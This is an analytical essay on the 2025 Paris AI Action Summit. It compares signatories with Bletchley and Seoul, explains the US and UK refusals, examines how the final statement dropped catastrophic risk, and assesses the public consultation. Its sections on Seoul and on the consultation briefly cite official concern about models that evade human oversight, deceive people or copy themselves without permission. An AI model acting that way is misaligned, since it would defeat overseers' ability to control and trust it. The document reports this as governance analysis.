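The figure of 61 is harder to explain. CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", but Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counts 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes its figure of 61 countries to an Élysée statement. Neither published list contains that many countries, so the number probably comes from an early tally that included some organisations.

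CSIS also compared its count of 61 signatories in Paris with 29 at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul, and called the Paris declaration the most inclusive. But the 11 are only the parties to the Seoul leaders' text. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) also includes the statement ministers issued a day later, which 27 states and the EU joined. Counting only states, the fair comparison is 28 at Bletchley, 27 at Seoul and 58 in Paris.

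### The lists name by name

Of the 28 states in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 22 also signed in Paris and six did not. Thirty-six states that had not been at Bletchley also signed.

| Group | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| At Bletchley and in Paris | 22 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates |
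| At Bletchley, not in Paris | 6 | Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States |
| Paris signatories that had joined the series after Bletchley | 2 | Mexico, New Zealand |
| New in Paris: EU members | 21 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
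| New in Paris: Group of 77 members | 7 | Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay |
| New in Paris: others | 6 | Armenia, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Norway, Serbia, Vatican |

Mexico and New Zealand had both signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, and New Zealand had also signed the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. That leaves 34 states that had never signed a text from the earlier summits.

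Twenty-one of the 34 were EU members, and the EU had already signed at Bletchley and Seoul on behalf of all its members. So only the other 13 had not signed before, either directly or through the EU. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all member states had agreed in a written vote by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit, that the European Commission should endorse the Paris Statement for the Union. After that vote, it would have been odd for a member not to sign in its own name.

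Dismissing the 21 altogether would be unfair, because Britain had invited six EU countries to Bletchley, most of them large, and governments such as Estonia's or Portugal's had as good a reason as any to resent being left out. But the argument that Paris was more inclusive is mainly about developing countries, and whether it holds for them depends on how inclusion is measured.

The Group of 77 is the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, with more than 130 members. The table's basic definition of the Global South is the Group of 77 plus China, and other rows use different definitions. Percentages are shares of all states that signed, unless the row gives another base.

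| Measure | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 28 | 27 | 58 |
| EU members | 6 | 5 | 27 |
| Group of 77 and China | 12 (43%) | 10 (37%) | 17 (29%) |
| Group of 77 and China, as a share of non-EU states | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Group of 77 without China and high-income members | 7 (25%) | 6 (22%) | 12 (21%) |
| Group of 77 and China, plus Kazakhstan, Mexico and Türkiye | 13 (46%) | 12 (44%) | 19 (33%) |
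| African states | 3 (11%) | 3 (11%) | 7 (12%) |

By any of these definitions, between four and six more developing states signed in Paris than at Bletchley. The strict definition, which leaves out rich members such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, shows a rise from seven to twelve, the largest proportional increase after the African count. But the Global South's share of the signatories fell, except for Africa's, which barely changed. If EU members are left out, the Global South's share is almost exactly what it was at Bletchley. About seven in eight members of the Group of 77 did not sign in Paris.

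The Philippines and Saudi Arabia, both developing countries, signed at Bletchley and Seoul but not in Paris, which also counts against the claim that the wider agenda made AI governance more inclusive. Israel and Türkiye did the same. These four got little attention because commentators focused on the United States and the United Kingdom. Their reasons for not signing may have had nothing to do with the text, since a government can miss a signature because it sent a junior delegation or ran out of time.

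### Invitations and agendas

Everyone represented at Bletchley is on its list, which begins "The countries represented were". Britain had capped the guest list, so the number of signatures mostly reflects the number of invitations. If Britain had invited 60 governments to discuss the same narrow subject, it might well have got 60 signatures. Governments that had turned down a narrower text and then accepted the broader one would be better evidence that the wider agenda made the difference.

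Only China, Brazil and Ireland might look like states won over by the wider agenda in Paris. They signed at Bletchley, were missing from the ministers' statement in Seoul, and signed in Paris. But the Bletchley text they signed was the narrowest of the three. The Seoul statement was already broader, with separate parts on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and it was more specific about dangers such as models that evade human oversight. The sequence would fit a government that is happy to sign general texts but wary of detailed ones at least as well as it fits one that wanted a wider agenda. It would also fit three delegations that were not in Seoul to sign.

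Host countries also tend to invite governments they already have ties with. All three African states at Bletchley (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) belong to the Commonwealth. Of the seven Group of 77 members that were new in Paris, four (Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco and Senegal) were once under French colonial rule. Their signatures still count, and a series that moves from host to host will reach different regions over time. But French diplomacy might have brought these governments to Paris whatever the summit's subject.

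### China's return

Defenders of the Paris summit mention China and India most often among its signatories. Both had already signed at Bletchley, but China had not signed at Seoul, so regaining its signature in Paris had some value.

Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier, spoke for China at the summit and offered to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share AI's achievements. PYMNTS reports that he also spoke of a "community with a shared future for mankind", a stock phrase of Chinese foreign policy. His offer covered both safety and development, so it doesn't show which persuaded Beijing to sign. *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, emphasises the inclusive approach, the public interest and digital divides. This suggests at least that Beijing found it useful to be associated with these subjects.

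China's most interesting contribution on safety came before the leaders met, at a panel discussion between Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yoshua Bengio. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she thanked him for his "very, very long" safety report. The Chinese version was about 400 pages, and she had not finished it.

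They also disagreed about open-source AI. Fu argued that it is the most effective protection against harm because anyone can inspect and improve it, and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals can misuse open systems too, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in the Chinese assistant DeepSeek than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI had not shared. Fu regretted that relations between China and the United States were getting worse just as the science advanced, because this hurt joint efforts to manage the risks.

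Fu also presented the AI Development and Safety Network, China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. She said the name was meant to stress collaboration, since there were already plenty of institutes. CSIS adds that the network works somewhat differently from the other two bodies. Even so, a Chinese expert with close ties to the state presented a new safety organisation in Paris and debated risk with the field's best-known advocate of caution. This is probably the best evidence from China that a broad summit can help safety work, but it is modest, because Fu no longer spoke for the government and China had also discussed safety at Bletchley.

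### What India gained

India, like China, had signed at an earlier summit, but its role had since changed. At Bletchley it was one guest among 28. In Paris, Narendra Modi co-chaired the summit and called for technology that is open to all, especially in the Global South.

India also helped prepare the summit. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, and Henri Verdier, a French diplomat, co-chaired the working group on governance. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society groups met for seven months to look for points of consensus. India also became one of nine founding members of the public-interest AI platform announced in the Paris Statement, and hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

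India's role as co-chair is better evidence of inclusion than a place on a list, because a co-chair can influence what everyone else is asked to sign. It adds to what Scharpf called input legitimacy. However, only one country, a large one, gained this influence, and the governance group had only one more state than the whole Bletchley summit. A host could also have shared the chair of a summit about catastrophic risk with India, so the gain came more from French diplomacy than from the wider agenda.

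### Britain's refusal

On the day Britain declined to sign, a government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, a Downing Street spokesman says, "This isn't about the US." In July, Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated the original explanation almost word for word.

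Few outsiders found this convincing. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether Britain objected to any particular passage or was trying to avoid upsetting Trump and American investors. John Tasioulas, in the Oxford comment, thought Britain refused partly because it was strategically aligning itself with the United States. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked in the Lords whether the government was going backwards after Bletchley and Seoul (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

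The sceptics have a point, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain sponsored, also lacked a detailed plan for global governance. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* reports that an anonymous source close to the government called the Paris declaration's wording "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that the text was too vague.

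However, Britain signed several other documents in Paris. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark lists agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effects on the workforce. France had added two of these subjects to the agenda, and a government that only wanted to please Washington would have had good reason to avoid the sustainability agreement. Clark also writes that British officials worked hard on the text but could not reach agreement on every part.

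If Britain's stated reasons are sincere, it accepted the new subjects but objected that the main text had too little on security. That would weaken the inclusion defence, because France could probably have met the objection by adding a few firmer sentences without dropping any of its five tracks, although some of the other signatories might then have objected.

### The American refusal

The United States gave no formal explanation for not signing. Reuters reported on the day that Washington had not immediately given a reason, so the public evidence consists of Vance's speech and what unnamed officials told reporters.

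Nover (2025) reports in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* that Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He complained that the EU's rules on online content and data protection censored American companies and burdened small ones. He also cautioned against working with authoritarian regimes, a remark most listeners took to be about China. He said that the United States leads in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way", according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke.

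CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. An official from a signatory country who took part in the talks also told reporters that the language on multilateralism had put the United States off. Most of these themes came from the wider agenda, so critics can argue that France filled the text with words the new administration was bound to reject.

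The defenders reply that the administration had changed and that no agenda would have persuaded the United States to sign. The Seoul texts strongly support this reply. In May 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States signed a leaders' declaration that promoted gender and linguistic diversity, environmentally sustainable technology, narrower digital divides and cooperation through the UN. Nine months later it refused to sign a text with many of the same themes. The biggest change in between was the election. Worldcrunch's *Why The Paris AI Summit Was Far More About Politics Than Technology* points out that the Paris Statement was the first international document drafted since Trump's return to office. It argues that Washington objected to the worldview behind the text, not its language.

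A return to the Bletchley agenda would hardly have helped either, given how Vance spoke about safety. It is less clear whether the administration would have accepted a short text on opportunity and security without the disputed words. The organisers do not seem to have counted on an American signature, and a source close to them told PYMNTS that they had expected the refusal. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version sent to EU governments on 7 February, describes only "a minor update in the title". Three weeks after Trump took office, the hosts were keeping the text even though they knew he would probably reject it.

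That was a defensible choice, since removing the references to inclusion might have lost them support among the governments they had worked hardest to attract. But it also contributed to the loss of American and British support. Nearly all the leading AI companies outside China are American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Bletchley Declaration had the support of the governments responsible for almost all frontier development, while the Paris Statement had China and a number of countries with smaller developers, such as France. Most of that loss was due to the American election rather than the wider agenda, but 36 additional signatures do not make up for it in any agreement about catastrophic risk.

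### What a signature costs

*Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?* (2025), by the Australian think tank Per Capita, calls the non-binding Paris Statement a statement of intent, though a significant one. A government gives up almost nothing by signing such a text. Its signature shows that it had no strong objection and was content to appear alongside the other signatories, which is useful to know about rivals such as China and Japan.

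A government's signature doesn't show which part of the text it liked. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) presents the Paris text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, so at least one signatory did not think it was choosing inclusion over safety. Governments that disagreed about how much attention safety should get could still like the same text.

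A government could sign the statement without committing to much. Italy voted with the rest of the EU to endorse it, but in the same procedure recorded that it would decide later whether to join the public-interest AI platform, because there were "not enough details" about it. The platform was the main project the statement announced, and the most concrete.

Britain's refusal to sign is more informative than most of the signatures because it caused the government trouble. It embarrassed a close ally, and British ministers were still explaining it five months later. They must have had some reason to think it was worth the trouble, even if outsiders dispute what that reason was.

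Joining a project takes more commitment than signing a statement, and the Global South was fairly well represented among the platform's founders. Five of the nine (Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria) belong to the Group of 77. But all of them except Morocco had already signed at Bletchley, so only one of the group's seven newcomers became a founder.

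## What the signed texts say about catastrophic risk

If the wider agenda broadened support for work on catastrophic risk, the governments that joined in Paris should have endorsed some of that work in writing. Comparing the summit texts shows what governments were willing to sign, but not what they did afterwards.

### Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* states that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Its signatories distinguished deliberate misuse from problems of control, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies that included safety tests and more openness from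 developers. They also backed an international research network, resolved to bring in more countries, and agreed to meet again in 2024.

Much of the Bletchley Declaration is about issues other than catastrophic risk. The signatories mentioned housing, jobs, education, bias and privacy, called these issues "critically important", and welcomed help for developing countries that wanted to build up their own AI capacity. The criticism that Bletchley was narrow fits the meeting better than the declaration.

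The Seoul leaders' declaration says little about particular dangers. In an annex, the leaders set out how their countries might cooperate on safety science, for example by monitoring incidents, sharing information about models and designing tests together. Their ministers were much more specific the next day, in a statement reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

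The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" with "the ambition of" developing proposals, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a commitment by 27 nations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing frontier AI, also treats having states define thresholds as an agreed next step for the summits.

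The firmest promises in the summit series came from companies. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) commits sixteen firms to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, explaining how they chose them, and publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit. The firms also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each firm chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The thresholds should also match any relevant international agreements that this government has joined. The ministers' proposals could have been a first step towards an international agreement on thresholds.

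Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul promise days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. The December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework. All twelve had made the Seoul promise, but the list does not include the three Chinese signatories or France's Mistral AI. So even a precise promise with a deadline is weak evidence of what a signatory will do.

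### The Paris Statement, paragraph by paragraph

The Paris Statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, has six paragraphs. In the first two, the signatories call for AI that serves the public interest and narrows digital divides, and for help for developing countries. They also insist that each country must own its "transition strategies". A note in the Élysée's version limits the text to civilian uses of AI.

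The third paragraph sets out six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work
- sustainability
- better-coordinated international governance

The statement then lists three actions, none of which is about frontier AI. Nine founding members launched the public-interest AI platform. Participants discussed AI and energy, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The platform may support "audit" projects, which could include safety tests, but the signatories did not say that they would.

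In the fourth paragraph of the summit statement, the signatories call for a "global reflection" on a long list of subjects that begins with safety and ends with intellectual property. They also reaffirm their commitment to start a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Both came from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024.

The safety paragraph comes fifth and is 69 words long. The signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on AI safety, and note the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency. Technology companies commonly use "trust and safety" for their work against abuse and fraud on online platforms, and both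 promises would fit that meaning.

The last paragraph lists four upcoming events: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. It does not mention the next summit in the series, which India was to host.

| Text | Dangers it names | What signatories undertook | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Study frontier risks together and develop national policies | Another meeting in 2024 |
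| Seoul leaders' declaration and annex | A "broad range of risks" | Support safety institutes and cooperate on safety science | The Paris summit |
| Seoul ministers' statement | Chemical and biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | Promote outside testing and help identify thresholds for severe risk | Proposals on thresholds before Paris |
| Paris Statement | Risks to information integrity | Keep addressing those risks and continue work on transparency | UN panel and dialogue; four international events |

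Some form of the word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration and once in the Paris Statement. The Paris text does not mention weapons, loss of control or thresholds. It also omits the International AI Safety Report, although the Seoul ministers had looked forward to its publication before the Paris summit and Bengio's team had delivered it on time.

### What changed between the drafts

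EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and could comment in writing, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The register entry in the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that Austria sent written comments. The version the governments received on 4 February took account of the governments' feedback.

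Two drafts of the final statement are public. Transformer published one, dated 30 January, in *Leaked*, and the Council secretariat sent the other, the Élysée's 7 February version, to EU delegations. The safety paragraph is identical in both drafts and the final statement.

The Council draft and the final text differ in substance only in the paragraph on governance. In the draft, the participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final text they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums. The leaked draft already contained the final wording, so either the organisers changed the sentence and then changed it back, or the Council document used an older version.

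The mapping did exist. Singh and Verdier explain that their working group compiled a review of AI governance initiatives, based on what the organisations involved reported about themselves. The co-chairs decided not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those reports, but they made it available for later work at the UN. The organisers may have dropped the sentence to avoid advertising an unpublished document, but removing it did not change what the signatories accepted about catastrophic risk.

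In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States had demanded a text without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists the same three objections. The final text still refers to the environment and the UN. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office. Drafts from earlier in January might have contained more on the subject.

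The hosts may have dropped catastrophic risk early to satisfy Washington, or they may never have meant to include it. Bouverot thought there was no evidence for loss of control, which makes the second explanation plausible. After the leak, critics demanded that the organisers add catastrophic risk to the text. The organisers still left it out, but kept two subjects that Washington disliked just as much.

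### What the defence can claim

The Paris text does not reject the earlier summits. Thirty-six states that had not attended the Bletchley summit agreed that it had been "essential" to cooperation on safety. China commended the Seoul summit even though it had not signed the ministers' statement there. Governments that cared mainly about jobs or access to AI also accepted that the benefits of AI depend on safety, and that statement is useful to cite in later talks with them.

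The Paris text commends the summits but only notes the company commitments. The leaders in Seoul had also only noted them, so the Paris wording on the commitments is no weaker.

The reference to the UN is probably the defence's best evidence, because nearly every country is a member. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expected some of the work of writing a global scientific report on AI to move to the UN. A defender could argue that the Paris summit was right to leave the detail to a body that has more members and is more permanent than a series of summits. The essay on eTrade for all describes the change of direction as "not a step back but a leap forward". It sees the text's modesty as deliberate, and points out that the organisers called it a "statement" instead of a "declaration".

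These gains are real but small. A government can praise the Bletchley summit without accepting its conclusion that AI could cause a catastrophe. The promise on the UN panel and dialogue repeated what UN members had agreed five months earlier, and the signatories did not ask either body to look at catastrophic risk. The Paris text also contains nothing about thresholds that a later government could use to revive that work.

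### Reactions to the leak

Stuart Russell's charge of unprecedented negligence was about the leaked draft, as Transformer makes clear, but it applies equally to the final text, which is almost identical. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, thought the draft contained only platitudes, with nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He predicted that it would not suit the new American administration and suggested that Britain consider refusing to sign as well. An anonymous expert wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for companies to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) within a few years.

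Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, complained that the draft "fails to even mention these risks" (quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025)). His institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS.

The safety paragraph briefly mentions transparency and previous commitments, so some of the criticism went too far. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger thezvi wrote that there was not a word in the text about either.

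People who shared the summit's wider concerns were disappointed too. In *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies quotes David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, who thought the text did not adequately address AI's real-world harms or inequality between countries. Nicolas Moës, who runs the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, was more positive. He told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", but he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks. The text was therefore thin on most subjects, but it did announce something new on energy and the public interest.

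### Did the number of signatories make the text vague?

Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, looking for the lowest common denominator often produces platitudes. If this happened in Paris, the text lost its substance because more countries had to agree to sign it.

The texts give this explanation only limited support. Twenty-three of the 58 states that signed in Paris, including China, had already accepted the word "catastrophic" by endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which has passages on weapons and on systems that evade oversight. That statement also has seven paragraphs on innovation and inclusivity, so it covered both agendas. The public drafts do not show a strong safety paragraph becoming weaker as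 more governments commented.

On the available evidence, the hosts' own priorities, possibly reinforced by American pressure, explain the omission at least as well as the number of countries does. There is no public record that France offered the new signatories the Bletchley wording and they refused it, though the drafters may have expected objections from newcomers and written something vague from the start.

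Ó hÉigeartaigh instead argues in his RUSI essay that putting extreme risks, rapid AI development and social harms on one agenda would set their supporters against each other and weaken the results on all three. He wants a separate process for safety and security. The Seoul ministers' statement suggests that a combined text can still be specific, although fewer than half as many states had to agree on it as on the Paris statement.

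### No condition on the benefits

None of the four texts makes help with AI conditional on safety practice. The Paris signatories offer developing countries support with data, computing power and training, and ask for nothing in return. Their statement that benefits depend on safety is a general observation and places no obligation on recipients. The annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration comes a little closer to setting a condition, because it presents shared safety science as a way for countries to share AI's benefits fairly.

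France already had proposals that could have formed such a bargain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists three from the commission that Bouverot co-chaired: a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. The organisers could have offered the computing power to countries that accepted the standards. Only the fund has a clear counterpart in the Paris Statement, the public-interest AI platform.

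Talks about benefits can sometimes help with risks even without a formal bargain. In an essay for RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet cite the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, where governments sent technical experts to share knowledge. Those contacts drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create a forum for nuclear governance in the middle of the Cold War. The precedent supports the inclusion defence, but it depended on experts from rival governments meeting to discuss the technology itself. The Paris signatories commended the summits that had brought such experts together on frontier AI but did not arrange for them to meet again.

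## Who was consulted, who attended and who had a say

The organisers of the Paris summit promised a part in it to companies, charities, researchers and the general public, as well as governments. *IA : la voie citoyenne*, by the Conseil national du numérique, a French advisory council, records a public meeting that the council helped to hold three days before the summit. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, said there that her goal was to make the summit as inclusive as possible. Taking part could mean attending, speaking or having some power over the result, and the hosts were much more willing to let people attend than to give them that power.

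### Ten times as many guests

By CSIS's figures, Paris had more than 1,000 participants and Bletchley had at most 100. The French Foreign Ministry counts 28 heads of state or government, 468 business leaders and 500 representatives of civil-society organisations, plus 4,200 people from the AI business at the Station F event. These are the host's own numbers, and the ministry does not define civil society, which can include anything from a small charity to a think tank with corporate donors. Even if only half of the 500 were counted, they would still outnumber all the participants at Bletchley.

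The Paris Statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, opens by saying that participants came from over 100 countries, but that figure covers participants of every kind, including companies and academics. A member of the steering committee writes in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* (2025) that more than 80 governments attended. Only 58 states signed the statement, so at least 20 governments must have attended without signing. The summit therefore reached more governments than the list of signatories suggests, although its wider agenda did not persuade all of them to sign.

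The new subjects probably explain part of the increase in other guests. Britain could have invited more people to discuss catastrophic risk, but a trade union has little reason to send anyone to such a meeting. In Paris, Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI Global Union, was due to speak in the Grand Palais. In her prepared remarks, she warned that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years, Axios reported.

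Seven governments also said they were interested in joining the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum separate from the summits. Its 44 members met in Paris and discussed admitting more countries. Six of the seven (Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco and Romania) had just signed a text from the summit series in their own name for the first time. Membership would give them a regular say, which a summit invitation does not, but the ministry's memo records only their interest.

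### The preparations

The steering committee included members from outside governments and international institutions. One of them, Partnership on AI's representative, describes regular working-group consultations and open calls for ideas on all five themes.

It is harder to tell how many people did sustained work. The official account of the preparations puts the contact groups' membership at more than 800, but the foreign ministry's memo uses the same number for researchers, entrepreneurs and creators who contributed to nearly 100 events around the world. It matters which description is right, because someone who attends a working group for six months has many more chances to influence its conclusions than someone who speaks at one event.

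The governance group is the best documented, and about a fifth of its members came from civil society. This gave civil society a real role in the preparations, but the group's membership does not show who drafted the Paris Statement.

The organisers also consulted the public about the summit itself. Before Bletchley, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* had pointed to a consultation on plans for regulating AI in Britain. Afterwards, City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement* argued that the public should have a bigger part in what followed.

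### Asking the public online

Five organisations ran the French consultation in partnership with the presidency: the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, the Conseil national du numérique, The Future Society and Make.org, which runs consultation websites. The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent supported the consultation. According to *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society* (2024), anyone could take part, in English or French, and the organisers would receive a summary in December.

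The question was "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" People could post short proposals and vote for or against other people's, or stay neutral. Between 18 September and 4 November 2024, 11,661 people cast 121,325 votes, about ten each. Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) sorts 502 accepted proposals by the votes they received and groups similar ones into 15 "popular" and nine "controversial" ideas. The table shows ten of these ideas and gives the share of votes in favour for the four that Make.org singles out in its online results.

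| Idea | Proposals | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor AI's expansion and better define its role in society | 34 | Popular (86% in favour) |
| Limit AI to specific uses and sectors | 27 | Popular |
| Harmonise ethics and global governance | 20 | Popular (85%) |
| Use AI to safeguard democracies | 13 | Popular (84%) |
| Strengthen legal frameworks | 12 | Popular (81%) |
| Limit AI's environmental impact | 10 | Popular |
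| Manage AI's effects on work | 8 | Popular |
| Use AI on public-interest problems | 17 | Controversial |
| Stop using AI | 14 | Controversial |
| Give as many people as possible access to AI | 10 | Controversial |

People voted on individual proposals rather than on "monitor AI's expansion" as a whole, and Make.org put a proposal in the popular group only if more than 63 per cent of its votes were in favour. The 86 per cent is therefore the average agreement with proposals already selected for their popularity, and it leaves out any proposals for monitoring AI that did not pass the threshold.

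The participants also chose themselves. People aged 55 or over cast 53 per cent of the votes but make up 42 per cent of the comparison population. Most of that over-representation came from people aged 55 to 64, since those aged 65 or over cast 29 per cent of the votes and make up 26 per cent of the population. People aged 35 to 44 cast half their proportional share. Many participants seem to have been unusually hostile to AI, since 44 per cent of the votes on a proposal to ban it outright were in favour and 38 per cent against.

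The Future Society says the participants came from around the world, but the published results don't break them down by country. The population figures used for comparison come from INSEE, the French statistics office, and many of the popular proposals are for standards, regulation or an agency at the European level. Both facts suggest that the participants were mostly French and European. The consultation is therefore poor evidence that people in developing countries had a say, which is the most important claim in the inclusion defence.

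A panel of citizens chosen by lot would have been a better method than the online consultation. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, which hosted Chappaz's meeting, had included such citizens in its own commission on AI. One of them, Martine D., told the meeting that she had learned a great deal from hearings with people in the field and that inclusive dialogue makes decisions more legitimate. A panel drawn from several countries would have been much smaller than the online consultation, but its members would not have been self-selected, and they would have had time to learn about the subject and change their minds.

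### Did the public want more control of risk?

Participants wanted AI under firmer control, even though the question invited them to think about its benefits. The most popular idea included proposals to keep AI under human control and prevent a "potential loss of control", the danger for which Bouverot said there was no evidence. Other popular proposals asked for regular reports on AI like those of the UN's climate panel, and for independent researchers to have access to AI models. At the meeting before the summit, Axel Dauchez, the president of Make.org, said that participants were fairly open to AI but demanded very active vigilance. They accepted it as an aid to human decisions but not as a replacement for them.

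This does not amount to public support for the Bletchley agenda. None of the 15 popular ideas is specifically about frontier models or biological weapons, and the proposals on control also covered everyday matters, such as keeping human contact in teaching. The popular ideas also covered disinformation, privacy and jobs. Participants worried about issues on both agendas, and many would probably have been content with a summit that kept all five French tracks and also adopted strict rules.

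The results fit less well with the French emphasis on access and public-interest AI. Participants were divided over paying for wider access, and over using AI against problems such as food shortages and homelessness. They supported AI for medical diagnosis and predicting natural disasters, so they didn't reject public-interest AI in general. But they agreed much more readily on limits, and a host guided by the consultation would have given limits more attention.

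The Future Society consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. The experts asked for international scientific cooperation on AI risks, a report card on company commitments and clear thresholds for oversight. They also wanted a task force on labour market disruption and mandatory efficiency standards for AI. Constance Bommelaer de Leusse, one of the organisers, told the meeting before the summit that experts and citizens agreed on most of their hopes and solutions.

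The report card addressed an obvious weakness of the Seoul commitments, which left companies to report on themselves. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems without exposing private data, helped to inspire the idea. Its *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* rightly says that nothing held companies to the many promises they had made at earlier summits. It also proposes common auditing standards and a framework for joint tests by the national safety institutes, though OpenMined had an interest in such work.

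### What became of the requests

| Request | Who made it | Outcome in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Action against disinformation | Citizens and experts | A promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity |
| Stronger, harmonised laws | Citizens | No new legal commitment in the Paris Statement |
| Scientific work on AI risks | Citizens and experts | Renewed support for a UN panel; Bengio's report, already under way |
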